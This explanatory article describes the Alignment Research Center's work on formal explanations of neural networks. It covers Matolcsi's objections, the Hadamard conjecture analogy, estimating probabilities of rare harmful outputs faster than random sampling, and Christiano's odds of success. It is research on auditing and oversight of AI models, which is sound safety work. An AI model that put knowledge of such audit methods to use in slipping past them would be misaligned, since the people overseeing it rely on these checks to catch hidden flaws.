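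David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the center who wrote *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, raises a more specific difficulty. The Hadamard conjecture states that for every size divisible by four, there is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected this to be true, but the center's researchers could find no simple argument for it, so they had to believe either that the conjecture was false or that everyone had missed a simple explanation.

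If good explanations of networks exist, they could help an auditor without any comparison between models. *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a harmful output that requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of all three is 1 in 10¹⁸. Estimating that probability by running the network on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the three probabilities separately would take about three million. The calculation would work even if every other model had the same flaw. The regularity explanation, by contrast, relies on patterns common to many networks.

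The center has made some progress with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method that estimates the average output of wide networks with random weights more efficiently than running them on random inputs. According to *AlgZoo*, matching random sampling on most of its larger trained networks could be a major breakthrough, though the largest has only 1,408 weights.

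Matolcsi's main worry is that an explanation has to take some facts as given. It can take as given that "Obama" follows "Barack" in the training data, but an explanation that took the model's good behaviour in tests as given would be useless to an auditor. In a 2026 reply, a researcher at the center proposes taking only facts about the data as given, preferring simple ones, and explaining all the computation that follows from them. "The model always behaves nicely" would not count as simple, because stating it precisely would take about as much information as the model itself contains.

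In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead the center in 2026, considers it very likely that good explanations exist for all computations. He puts the chance that finding them for neural networks is not much harder than training the networks below 50%, and the chance of achieving the center's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.
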